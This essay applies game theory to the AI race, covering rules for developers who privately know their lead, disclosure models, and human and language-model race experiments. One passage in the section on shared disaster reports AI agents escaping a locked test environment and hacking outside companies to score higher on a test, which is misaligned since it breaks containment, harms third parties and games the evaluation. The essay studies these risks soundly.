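# Designing rules for competing AI developers who each know their own lead

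## The race, the prize and what each developer knows

An AI race is a contest among companies or countries to be the first to build artificial intelligence far more capable than any that exists now. The main companies are Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. Chinese developers such as Moonshot are not far behind. Many of the people in the race think it is going too fast. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for *pacing*, which means deliberately keeping capability growth below the fastest possible speed. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google and Musk soon voiced their support (Fudenberg and Koh, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, 2026).

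A *rule* here means a binding agreement or law on the developers' speed, safety work, disclosure or sharing of the gains. It is hard to write one that every developer will sign, because one of them has a *lead*, meaning that its best model, released or not, is ahead of its rivals' best. A rule that treats everyone alike takes the most from whoever is ahead, and outsiders can only partly tell who that is. Economists study such problems in mechanism design, the theory of how to write rules for people who know things that the rule-maker doesn't.

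### Why arriving first may pay far more

The *prize* is the profit or power that goes wholly or mostly to the developer who arrives first. Most industries have no such prize, and the second-best carmaker still sells plenty of cars. AI may be different because AI now helps build AI. Anthropic's engineers ship on average eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*, as it hands more of the work to its own models. If models ever do most or all of AI research, the developer with the best model will also have the best researchers, and can use them to build a better model still. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) calls the strong form of this view the dominance doctrine, which holds that whoever reaches that point with even a small lead can extend it until nobody can catch up.

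The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a lab's progress from the point where AI automates machine-learning engineering to the point where it surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan assumes that the same quantity of chips yields research ten times as fast at the end as at the start. At full speed, the lab takes 18 months to finish and about 15 months to reach the halfway mark. A rival on the same path but three months behind would therefore be only about halfway when the leader finished. These numbers describe a scenario, not any real lab.

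So far, the market looks like a series of modest prizes, each lasting a few months, rather than one enormous one. No paid model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google has stayed on top for long, and models that anyone can download trail the closed ones by about four months on average, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. The price of having AI process a given amount of text at a given quality has fallen 97% since the end of 2024. Yet more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in its latest quarter came from models less than six months old. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) suggests that a single large prize might also fail to appear because several developers reach the technology at about the same time, or because spies and independent discovery make it impossible to monopolise.

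None of this refutes the dominance doctrine, which is a claim about what happens after AI takes over the research, and that hasn't happened yet. But what developers believe matters more for designing rules than whether they are right. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that the accuracy of claims about first-mover advantage is somewhat beside the point if decision makers believe them. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), reads the prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing as claiming that the company will lose to its rivals if it does not get its AI to build better AI. Prospectuses routinely list unlikely risks, so this is weak evidence of what executives privately expect. Better evidence is the at least $417 billion the company has committed since late 2025 to renting chips and servers, which is nearly 13 years of sales at the pace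 of early 2026.

### A danger that nobody bears alone

A *shared disaster* is a catastrophe that any one developer can cause and that destroys every developer's payoff. Anthropic's prospectus mentions "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. One company's mistake has already affected others on a much smaller scale. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment, reached the open internet and hacked at least two outside companies to score higher on a cybersecurity test. The damage was minimal, but Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a swarm of agents with the same faults and greater abilities could have been catastrophic. He worries that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet.

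Each developer has less reason to avoid a danger it shares with its rivals. A lab that speeds up keeps the whole benefit of arriving sooner but bears only part of the extra danger, because a catastrophe would ruin its rivals' businesses too. In Gan's model of three competing labs, the period lasts 18 months if they race, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. A common rule chosen to maximise their joint payoff would stretch it to 69 months and cut the probability to 4.1%. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then sets the pull of the prize at whatever strength makes the labs race that fast. The model therefore shows how strong that pull would have to be, but not how strong it is.

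*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) has the same combination of a prize for the winner and a danger shared by all. This produces what the paper calls a "suicide region", where developers rush to deploy even though they expect a net loss from doing so once they account for the risk.

A rule is worth having only if what developers do affects the danger. If the chance of disaster were fixed, slowing down would only postpone both the benefits and the danger. As Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the risks depend heavily on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it. It matters how carefully developers train a model, how well they can look inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong.

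### Why the lead stays partly hidden

*Private information* is what a developer knows about its own progress and its rivals do not. AI developers have a lot of it, mainly because they use their best models internally before selling them. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 all seem to have been used this way, according to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025). *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which draws on more than two dozen sources, reports that by November 2026 both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than any available to the public. An Anthropic mathematician used one of them, a research version of Claude, to produce the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem that had been open for more than 150 years. Rivals can infer from such a result that a hidden model exists, but they get only a rough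 idea of how good it is at anything else. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) points out that outsiders have particular trouble assessing the very best unreleased models.

A company that uses its strongest hidden model to speed up its own research is also making choices that set the timetable for later public releases, and *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) stresses that no outside observer can scrutinise those choices. Labs may become more secretive. Of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half expected labs to keep models capable of AI research to themselves, and only 20% expected a public release. The sample is small, and some participants said that the need to earn money from the models, leaks by insiders and a culture of boasting could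 work against secrecy.

Methods are harder to observe than models. Gan notes that even labs that publish their models keep some research private. Figures on how well a lab's training is going are normally trade secrets too, so OpenAI surprised people in November 2026 by publishing some. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Jakub Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, released the company's record on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text after its basic training. He admitted that this "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand". Hindustan Times reported in *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* that no comparable figures from other labs were available.

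Even a published score can be misleading. Mowshowitz observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, have similar perplexity scores. Nearly all of the progress between them came from later stages of training, which perplexity does not capture.

Compute (chips, data centres and the electricity to run them) is the most visible of the three, because contracts on that scale are hard to conceal and listed companies have to disclose them. But outsiders can't tell from a company's total compute how it will divide its chips between serving customers and doing research, and in Gan's model that division sets the speed of the race.

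A lead is a comparison, and each developer can see only its own side of it. A company that compares its unreleased model with its rival's public one will tend to think it is further ahead than it is. Each developer therefore negotiates based on its *win chance*, its own estimate of the probability that it wins the prize if everybody races. Two rivals' estimates need not add up to 100%.

### Two conditions and three moments

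Two tests apply to any rule in this setting. The *participation condition* requires that each developer expects to do at least as well under the rule as it would by racing without it. Otherwise it has no selfish reason to sign. The *truthful-reporting condition* requires that no developer gains by misstating its lead, which matters whenever the rule uses information that only the developers have.

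It is easy to design a rule that gets developers to report their leads honestly, or one that gets them to sign, but harder to do both. If every developer receives the same share of the prize whatever it reports, nobody gains from lying, but a developer far ahead may prefer to race. If developers that report larger leads receive larger shares, the true leader may be glad to sign, but the others have a reason to exaggerate. Much of the theory of agreements under private information is about meeting both conditions at once.

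How hard the conditions are to meet depends on what people know when they agree:

- Before anyone knows its position, all developers face the same prospects and can judge a rule on its general merits. The veil of ignorance, a device from political philosophy, tries to recreate this situation for people who already know where they stand.
- After each developer knows only its own position, some have a private reason to refuse, and the others can't be sure who or why. AI developers in late 2026 are roughly here.
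- After all positions are public, the parties can fit the terms to the lead, since nobody can usefully lie about it. The leader can also see exactly how strong its hand is.

Economists call these moments *ex ante*, *interim* and *ex post*. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* uses a similar division, with capabilities unknown, private or public, to study how dangerous the race becomes. The moments are states of knowledge, not dates. A company can make its capabilities public by opening its records, or by releasing a model after some delay, but it can't go back to not knowing them.

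### A worked example

The numbers in this example are made up for illustration. Two developers compete for a prize worth 100. If they race, there is a 30% chance of a disaster that leaves both with nothing. Both are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about the average payoff, so a 50% chance of 100 is worth 50 to them.

Suppose two developers each have a 50% chance of winning a prize worth 100, and the race ends without disaster 70% of the time. Each expects 0.7 × 0.5 × 100 = 35. Under a rule that cuts the chance of disaster to 10% and splits the prize equally, each would expect 0.9 × 50 = 45, so both would agree to it.

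Suppose instead that one developer learns, before signing, that it has an 80% chance of winning. Racing is now worth 0.7 × 0.8 × 100 = 56 to it, while the rule is still worth 45, so it refuses to sign. Racing and the rule are worth the same when the win chance is 45 ÷ 70, or about 64%. Any developer that rates its chances higher than that will turn down an equal split.

The rule still benefits the two developers overall. It raises their expected total from 70 to 90, and the extra 20 is enough to make both better off if they divide it suitably. Under an 80/20 split, the leader expects 72 and its rival 18, compared with 56 and 14 if they race.

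| Win chance | Racing | Rule, equal split | Rule, 80/20 split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% each | 35 | 45 | – |
| 80% (leader) | 56 | 45 | 72 |
| 20% (rival) | 14 | 45 | 18 |

This works only if both developers know the lead. When the leader's chance of winning is 80%, both gain from any split that gives it between about 62% and 84% of the prize. For both to gain at even odds, each one's share must be between about 39% and 61%. These ranges don't overlap, so no fixed split works in both situations, and the terms have to depend on the lead. If the rule relies on developers to report their own leads, one at even odds can report an 80% chance of winning and collect 72 instead of 45. That leaves its rival with 18, less than the 35 the rival could have had by racing, so a rival that suspects a false report will not sign.

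Overconfidence can also prevent the deal, even if neither developer lies. If each believes it has a 70% chance of winning, each expects 49 from racing and rejects the equal split, though they can't both be right.

These results depend heavily on two assumptions. The first is that developers lose only the prize in a disaster. If each would also lose 100 of value it already has, a leader with an 80% chance of winning expects 26 from racing and 35 from the equal split, so it signs, and the tipping point rises to about 93%. Fudenberg and Koh similarly say of their own model, in which disaster only ends the firms' profits, that firms would find restraint easier to sustain if they also counted the harm to society. The second assumption is that racing carries a 30% risk of disaster. If that risk were above 55%, even a developer certain of winning would do better under the equal split, and at Gan's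 75% it would expect only 25 from racing. So two people who disagree about whether a leader would ever sign may be disagreeing about how dangerous the race is.

### What to ask of any rule

The participation condition is that a developer would be willing to sign the agreement. Whether it holds can differ between the leader and the other developers, and can change over time.

A rule that depends on the developers' leads must get that information from the developers or from someone able to check it. Developers may have reason to lie, and the example shows how much one can gain from a false report.

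Suppose both developers sign the equal split and one then races in secret. This raises the chance of disaster to 20%, but the cheater wins the whole prize if there is no disaster, so it expects 80 instead of 45. If both cheat, they are back at 35 each. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes this prisoner's dilemma in the industry, where more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies have signed a petition for an international framework because, they argue, no lab can slow down alone. Inspections could deal with this kind of cheating. They would not help with the developer that has an 80% win chance, because it does not prefer slowing together to racing together, as a prisoner's dilemma assumes everyone does.

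A third developer that never signed the agreement can still cause the disaster or take the prize. Fudenberg and Koh mention critics who fear that government intervention would mostly protect the companies already in front. The common rule in Gan's model maximises the labs' own payoffs and leaves out their customers' gains and everyone else's losses. The calculations above leave out the same gains and losses, although the 10% chance of disaster that remains after both developers have signed also threatens people who were never going to get any part of the 100.

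## How risk changes when the lead is unknown, private or public

The worked example assumed a fixed 30% chance of disaster in a race. In practice, that chance depends on how many precautions each developer skips, which depends partly on how far ahead or behind it thinks it is. A rule that changes what rivals know about each other therefore changes the risk, even if it does nothing else.

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) used a short mathematical model and came close to concluding that openness makes a race more dangerous. Most people would guess the reverse, because they expect developers who can't see their rivals to imagine the worst. A journal published the paper in 2016, and several later models extend it.

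### A race between skill and precautions

Several developers compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a *capability*, a number drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, with every value equally likely. Each then chooses a *safety level* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a developer down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The probability that the winner's AI works equals the winner's safety level. If it doesn't work, there is a disaster and everyone gets a payoff of 0. For example, a winner with a safety level of 0.8 causes a disaster 20% of the time.

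A developer's own success is worth 1 to it, and a rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e is *enmity*. If e is 0, the developer doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. The maximum skill level, µ, determines how much skill matters compared with haste. When µ is 0.5, dropping all precautions gains a developer twice as much as the widest possible difference in skill. When µ is 10, dropping them gains very little by comparison.

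Armstrong and colleagues solve their model of the race three times, changing only what the developers know. Each developer chooses its safety level once, without negotiation or binding rules. Each solution is an equilibrium, a set of safety levels from which no developer can gain by changing only its own.

**No developer knows any capability, including its own.** This seemed a fair description of the field in 2013, when organisations knew what money and people they had but not how hard AI was or which route would lead there. All n developers are in the same position, so they choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one of them cuts its safety level slightly, its chance of winning rises by the size of the cut divided by µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, it has raised the probability of disaster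 by the size of the cut. The gain and the loss balance when s = µ/(en).

**Each developer knows its own capability and nobody else's.** A weak developer knows it would rarely win with full precautions, so the extra danger from cutting them rarely makes it worse off. A strong developer expects to win and has a lot to lose from causing a disaster. Safety therefore rises with capability. A developer of capability x chooses a safety level of x/(en − e + 1), which for two developers is x/(1 + e).

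**Everyone knows everyone's capability.** Only the gap d between the top two developers matters. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without tempting the runner-up to overtake. If the leader's safety level is s, the runner-up has to drop to s − d to catch up, and winning is then worth s − d to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s to the runner-up. These values are equal when s = d/e, so the leader chooses that level. When the gap is narrow, the leader takes hardly any precautions.

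The safety level can never go above 1. That gives each case two formulas for the chance of disaster, one for small µ and one for large µ:

| What developers know | Winner's safety level | Chance of disaster, small µ | Chance of disaster, large µ | Changeover at µ = |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | µ/(en) | 1 − µ/(en) | 0 | en |
| Own capability x | x/(en − e + 1) | 1 − nµ/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)) | (en − e + 1)ⁿ/((n + 1)µⁿ) | en − e + 1 |
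| All capabilities | d/e | 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) | 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) + (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)µⁿ) | e |

### Why more knowledge can mean more danger

Take two bitter rivals (e = 1) whose capabilities can be anything from 0 to 2. The formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Capabilities | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | Both are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 and 1.4 | 0% | 20% | 80% |
| 1.6 and 0.4 | 0% | 20% | 0% |
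| Average over all possible pairs | 0% | 33% | 42% |

When neither developer knows either capability, both take full precautions, because each has an even chance of winning and doesn't want to spoil its own victory. Once each learns only its own capability, a developer at 1.6 lowers its safety level to 0.8 because its rival might be close. Publishing both capabilities can then raise or lower the leader's safety level. If the rival is at 1.4, the leader learns that the race is close and drops to 0.2, but if the rival is at 0.4, the leader learns that it can't be caught and returns to full precautions.

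Publishing the developers' capabilities raises the average risk across all possible pairs. In exactly half of these pairs, the weaker developer has less than half of the leader's capability, and publication halves the average risk, from 33% to 17%. In the other half, publication doubles the risk, from 33% to 67%. On these numbers, a regulator who cannot tell in advance which kind of pair it faces would do better to leave the capabilities private.

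The result weakens when rivals care less about who wins. With e = 0.5 and µ = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 50% if developers know no capabilities, not even their own, 78% if each knows only its own, and 67% if all are public. Haste matters so much here that even the strongest possible developer, seeing only its own capability, chooses a safety level of one third. A leader that could see a gap of 0.25 would choose one half. In *Racing to the Precipice*, risk is always lowest when no capabilities are known, but whether private or public information is more dangerous depends on the model's parameters.

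Adding competitors can lower the risk of disaster under private information while raising it under public information. Under private information, a disaster requires a weak winner, so every developer must be weak, which is less likely when there are more of them. Under public information, a disaster requires only one rival close behind the leader, which is more likely with more developers. With e = 0.5 and µ = 6, going from two developers to five cuts the risk from about 2% to 0.5% under private information and raises it from 8% to 19% under public information. At low µ, extra competitors raise the risk in every case.

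### When luck also decides the winner

In that model the tiniest advantage in score wins for certain. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, put luck into the race. Their racers are two countries pursuing a dangerous new military technology, but capability, safety and enmity work as before. What differs is the chance that a country wins, which is

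1/(1 + exp(−m × L)),

where L is its advantage in score and m is the *decisiveness* of the race. With an advantage of 0.2, a country wins 55% of the time if m is 1, 73% if m is 5 and 98% if m is 20. At m = 0 the winner is a coin toss. As m grows without limit, the race becomes the one that Armstrong and colleagues described.

Decisive races are generally more dangerous, because a small cut in precautions raises the chance of winning by more. Decisiveness also determines whether disclosure helps. Emery-Xu and colleagues compute the risk for µ = 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, and find public information safer than private information when m is below 6 and riskier above it. The threshold is specific to these values. With them, the two risks are also nearly equal at the extreme, where the formulas in the table above give about 49% for both.

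The switch happens because different countries take the risks in each case. With public information, the danger comes from well-matched rivals. In a decisive race, each can swing the result with a small cut in precautions, so both cut deeply. When luck plays a larger part, the same cut improves their odds much less, so they quickly restore their precautions. With private information, the danger comes from countries that know they are weak and gamble on catching up. Luck changes their calculation slowly, because a small change in m barely alters the odds of a country that expects to be well behind. As luck grows, risk therefore falls faster with public information than with private information. Countries that learn they are far apart still take fewer risks, as before, and eventually that benefit outweighs the harm done among close rivals.

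The two papers agree on most of the logic but disagree about one assumption. Armstrong and colleagues assume the highest score always wins, which makes near-ties as dangerous as possible. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat this as the extreme case of a more general race and show that disclosure does harm only when the race is close to that extreme. They also confirm that a race in which no developer knows its own capability is never riskier than one in which each developer knows its own.

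They also relax the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. When the loser's tests are dangerous too, the risk rises whether leads are unknown, private or public. This is because the loser tends to be the weaker and more reckless country, and each country gets less of the benefit of its own care. This version is closer to the shared disaster that AI developers face, but it doesn't explain why the papers disagree about disclosure, because the switch at m = 6 already appears when only the winner is dangerous.

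The market leader in AI changes often, which suggests that a lead today is a poor guide to who will be ahead next year. That would make the race not very decisive and m fairly low. If AI comes to do most AI research, a lead may start to reinforce itself, and m would rise just when the danger is greatest. Emery-Xu and colleagues see a similar change in the race for the atomic bomb. Around 1940, estimates of how much uranium a bomb needed ran from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists were still publishing their results on fission. By 1942 the American and British governments knew much better what a bomb would require. Spending on the project rose sharply, and it went ahead with its first test although the physicist Edward Teller and some colleagues still worried that a bomb could ignite the atmosphere. A disclosure rule that reduces risk in an early, uncertain stage could therefore increase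 it later in the same race.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also picked one historical case to illustrate each combination of knowledge and gap, so the cases can't count as a test. The space race illustrates a small public gap. Everyone could see that the Soviet Union had launched Sputnik in October 1957, and the United States hurried to launch its own satellite less than four months later. South Africa, which built six nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a race, illustrates a small private gap. Argentina and Brazil illustrate a large public gap, since both could have tried to build nuclear weapons and decided it wasn't worth it.

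The fourth case, a large gap that stayed private, is the most useful for designing a disclosure rule. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", hoping that the Americans would give up. Instead they believed they were behind and built missiles as fast as they could, and by 1961 they had 40 to the Soviets' four. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union could have prevented this buildup by proving how many missiles it had. That is doubtful, because the Americans learned the true numbers in 1961 and still went on to build more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, although the model predicts that a large and visible gap should calm both sides. The episode does show that a false report can be tempting and can backfire badly.

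### A pause out of self-interest

In both of those models, a disaster can be no worse than losing to a bitter enemy. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, remove that limit. Two countries each choose between pausing, with a safety level of 1, and racing, with a safety level of 0.85. A racing country that wins therefore causes a catastrophe 15% of the time, a rough figure based on surveys of AI researchers. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W represents enmity. A catastrophe costs both countries C, which can be as large as they fear.

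The odds of winning follow the same formula as in the race with luck. The model's measure of uncertainty, which Roussel and colleagues describe as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible at all, is mathematically 1/m. A country will keep to a pause that its rival is keeping if

C ≥ (W/0.15) × (1 − exp(−0.15m)) × q − 1,

where q is the rival's chance of winning when both behave alike.

With m = 10, W = 1 and two equal countries, both race if they put the harm from a catastrophe below about 1.6, which Roussel and colleagues call the Preemption world. If they put it above about 8.9, each prefers to pause whatever the other does (Safe Harmony). Between those thresholds is the Trust world, where each will pause if it believes the other will. Lowering m to 5 gives luck a larger role in the race and reduces the thresholds to 0.8 and 2.2, which makes a pause easier to keep.

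Getting both countries to pause is harder when one is ahead, because the laggard holds out longer. If the leader is ahead by 0.2 and m = 10, it will pause whatever its rival does once C passes about 1.4, but the laggard won't pause until C reaches 3.6. Between those values is the Subversion world, in which the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it.

The leader refused to sign in the worked example, but it is willing to pause in this model because one country still wins after both pause, and the leader keeps its 88% chance of being that country. The pause removes the danger, and the leader gives up nothing. A moratorium that really stopped superintelligence would eliminate the prize, and the leader would lose the most. The paper's result is therefore better read as support for a rule that slows everyone without changing the order of the race, rather than for such a moratorium.

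Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are coming to see C as higher, citing expert warnings, opinion polls and the new national AI safety institutes. These show growing concern, but none of them measures how a government would weigh a catastrophe against a rival's victory, which the thresholds depend on.

In the model both countries know who leads and by how much. Roussel and colleagues only conjecture that more uncertainty about relative capability would make a pause easier to sustain. One simple case supports this. If the gap stays at 0.2 and m at 10, but neither country knows which of them is ahead, each averages over the two positions and will keep to a mutual pause once C passes about 0.7, compared with 3.6 for a laggard that knows it is behind. But AI developers know their own models well and their rivals' poorly, and the conjecture is untested for that kind of uncertainty.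 In *Racing to the Precipice*, on which Roussel and colleagues base the conjecture, private information is sometimes the most dangerous state.

### People playing rival companies

All of these results assume that developers calculate correctly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people online to play a race for money and analysed data from 338 of them. Each participant played a company racing one other company and chose between Safe and Unsafe development in every round. Safe moved the company forward one step and Unsafe a step and a half. Unsafe also paid more in that round, whatever the rival did.

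Each race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and each later one. The company that had gone furthest won 100 units, worth £2, and tied companies split the prize. A winner could then suffer a setback and lose all its earnings from the race. The chance of this was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe.

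When the maximum risk was 90%, two players who always chose Unsafe would expect about 7 units each over nine rounds, compared with 59 if both always chose Safe. But a player who chose Unsafe once against a rival who always chose Safe would win the whole prize at a 10% risk, and so expect about 99 units. Players therefore had a strong incentive to get slightly ahead, even though both would do very badly if they always chose Unsafe.

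From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. The results did not support two predictions that Fernández Domingos and Han made before collecting data: that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and that a person's taste for gambling would predict Unsafe choices.

They then looked for patterns they had not planned to test. The clearest was imitation. Among participants who had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 80% higher if their rival had just chosen Unsafe. Position was also linked to risk-taking, but less reliably than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players chose Safe, each step of lead was associated with about 26% lower odds of choosing Unsafe, so players who were behind took more risks. This result is barely significant by the usual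 test (p = 0.048), and it is not significant (p = 0.11) in a version of the analysis that ignores players' opening moves. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimate points slightly the other way. Fernández Domingos and Han warn that these associations don't prove cause.

The experiment doesn't test how knowledge of the lead affects risk, because both players could always see each other's progress, choices and earnings. Luck didn't affect who won the race, since a lead of half a step was enough to win the whole prize. In the terms of the earlier models, this is a perfectly decisive race with public information, in which Armstrong and colleagues would expect close rivals to behave least safely. The results are consistent with that, but a version with hidden progress would be needed to show whether secrecy makes people safer. A setback wiped out only the winner's earnings, so nobody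 had to worry about a shared disaster. The stakes were a few pounds, in a session of about 20 minutes.

### Language models playing the same game

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, compared how 340 people and 420 language-model players, 60 for each of seven models, played this game. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The models ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, through 22% and 33% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5, to 83% for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average at 54%, but the rival's previous move, which was the strongest predictor of people's next choice, predicted very little about that model's.

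Races among three to five copies of a model show how hard it is to measure the effect of being behind. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when it was leading and 33% when it was last, which fits the idea that companies take more risks when they are behind. When the instructions described the company's head as a risk-taker, the order reversed, with leaders choosing Unsafe 63% of the time and those in last place 50%. Pham and colleagues suspect this is an artifact, because Unsafe choices move a company forward, so the companies in front are often the ones that have been choosing Unsafe all along. The human experiment has the same problem. GPT-5.4-nano's choices hardly varied with position but varied strongly with the description of the company's head. Across the models that played with the full range of such descriptions, going from the most cautious to the boldest raised the share of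 Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points.

The models may not have understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on the rules. It recalled them correctly 97% of the time but worked out the new state of the race after a move only 22% of the time. In another trial with this model, they retold the game as different stories, with the letters P and Q in place of Safe and Unsafe, and the share of Unsafe choices changed by as much as 34 percentage points. The seven models in the main comparison did not take the comprehension test, and some may well have done better. Still, a developer or government that used language models to rehearse a race would learn rather little about its rivals, because the results would depend heavily on how it worded the instructions.

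### What a disclosure rule needs beside it

These games can disprove general claims about risk. They show that neither publishing everyone's capabilities nor keeping them secret always makes a race safer, because each policy fails to do so in at least one consistent model. A regulator can't use these games to estimate how likely a disaster is, or what value m has in the AI industry. They leave out customers, courts and staff who quit in protest, and in the mathematical models each developer chooses only once.

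The race models give some reason for caution about publishing AI developers' leads in late 2026 without other measures. In these models, publication does harm when rivals are close and the race is decisive. The leading companies appear to be months apart at most, although their unreleased systems make this uncertain, and many of the people running these companies believe the race is decisive or soon will be. Emery-Xu and colleagues warned in 2023 that hype about rapid, certain progress could also raise the risk.

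The most capable developers would have reason to object to a rule that publishes everyone's capabilities. In the race between two bitter rivals with capabilities from 0 to 2, suppose that each knows only its own capability x and has to say whether it wants both numbers published. If they stay private, it wins with probability x/2 and its AI then works with probability x/2, so its expected payoff is x²/4. If they become public, its expected payoff is the same when x is 1 or less, and x/2 − 1/4 when x is higher. A developer with x = 2 would therefore expect 1 if capabilities stayed private and 0.75 if they were published. No developer gains from publication and those with x above 1 lose, so a rule that only published capabilities would fail the participation condition for exactly those developers.

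Secrecy can hinder trust and make agreements between developers harder to reach, as Armstrong and colleagues note. It can also make agreements harder to keep, since Fudenberg and Koh find that a longer delay before a lab's internal progress becomes visible makes breaking a pacing deal more tempting. In the racing models, developers can use news about their rivals only to decide how hard to race. Where a rule already limits everyone's speed, developers can use the same news to check whether the others are complying.

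This suggests that developers should accept the limit before they open their records. Then a company that discovers a rival close behind can't drop its precautions without breaking the rule. If the records open first, everyone is still free to react to what they learn. Laggards also need a reason to stay in the agreement, because their gamble on catching up makes private information dangerous and turns a leader's pause into the Subversion world. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest sharing technology with countries that turn out to be far behind, or paying them, so that they don't race.

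Risk also depends on what developers disclose. Revealing who leads is different from sharing the discoveries that produced the lead. Gan finds that labs slow down if all of them publish their capability findings at once, presumably because there is little reason to rush for a discovery that rivals will get the same day. A developer could also report its lead in confidence to an intermediary without telling its rivals. Whether the report is public or confidential, someone has to be able to check it. Estimates are a poor substitute for verified reports. In 1957 the US Air Force estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead in missiles, and the Americans did not learn that this was wrong until 1961.

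## Agreeing on equal shares before anyone knows who leads

In the worked example, two developers with even odds of winning both accepted an equal split, but a developer that believed its chance of winning was above 64% refused one. This suggests making the agreement early, while nobody can tell who will win. Similarly, a homeowner and an insurance company can agree on a policy that benefits them both before lightning hits the house, but not afterwards.

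### Imagined veils and real ones

In the 1950s the economist John Harsanyi asked which distribution of income people would choose if each had an equal chance of ending up with anyone's share. He concluded that they would choose the one with the highest average utility, where utility measures how much a person values an outcome.

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls imagined people behind a veil of ignorance who know nothing about their own status, race, wealth, abilities or temperament, as *Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases* summarises it. Unlike Harsanyi's people, they also don't know their odds of ending up in each position. Rawls thought they would therefore choose the arrangement whose worst position is least bad. He allowed economic inequalities only if they were "to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged members of society", a condition that *Reconstructing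 AI Ethics Principles* applies to AI.

Suppose two developers could choose between the equal split from the worked example, worth 45 to each, and a stricter rule that removes all danger of disaster but gives the leader 80 and its rival 20. Rawls would choose the equal split, because the worse-off developer gets 45 instead of 20. Harsanyi would choose the stricter rule, with its average of 50, if an extra unit were worth as much to a rich developer as to a poor one. If extra units lose value quickly as a developer gets richer, he would also choose the equal split.

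In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock considered people who know who they are when they choose a constitution. Because a constitution governs many decisions over a long time, nobody can foresee which side of each decision they will be on. Out of self-interest, they look for rules they could accept on either side.

The participation condition holds for a selfish leader only if the veil of ignorance is real. A leader with an 80% chance of winning can imagine that it doesn't know its position, and may conclude that an equal split is fair. But it still knows it would gain more by racing, so it will race if it is selfish. If it really doesn't know its position, it expects to gain more from the split, and will sign even if it doesn't care about fairness.

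A rule that depends on developers signing voluntarily needs a real veil of ignorance, meaning that they sign before anyone knows who leads. An imagined veil is more useful to a legislature or anyone else who can impose a rule. The legislature would also have to decide whether to imagine itself only as one of the developers or as anyone exposed to the disaster.

### A sure half or a gamble on everything

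*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) applies the argument to the race for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. The United States and China could promise now that whichever wins will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Both should want this, because a guaranteed 20% of all power and resources is worth more to a country than a 20% chance of having everything. They would have to agree before either wins, because the winner would have no reason to make the promise by then.

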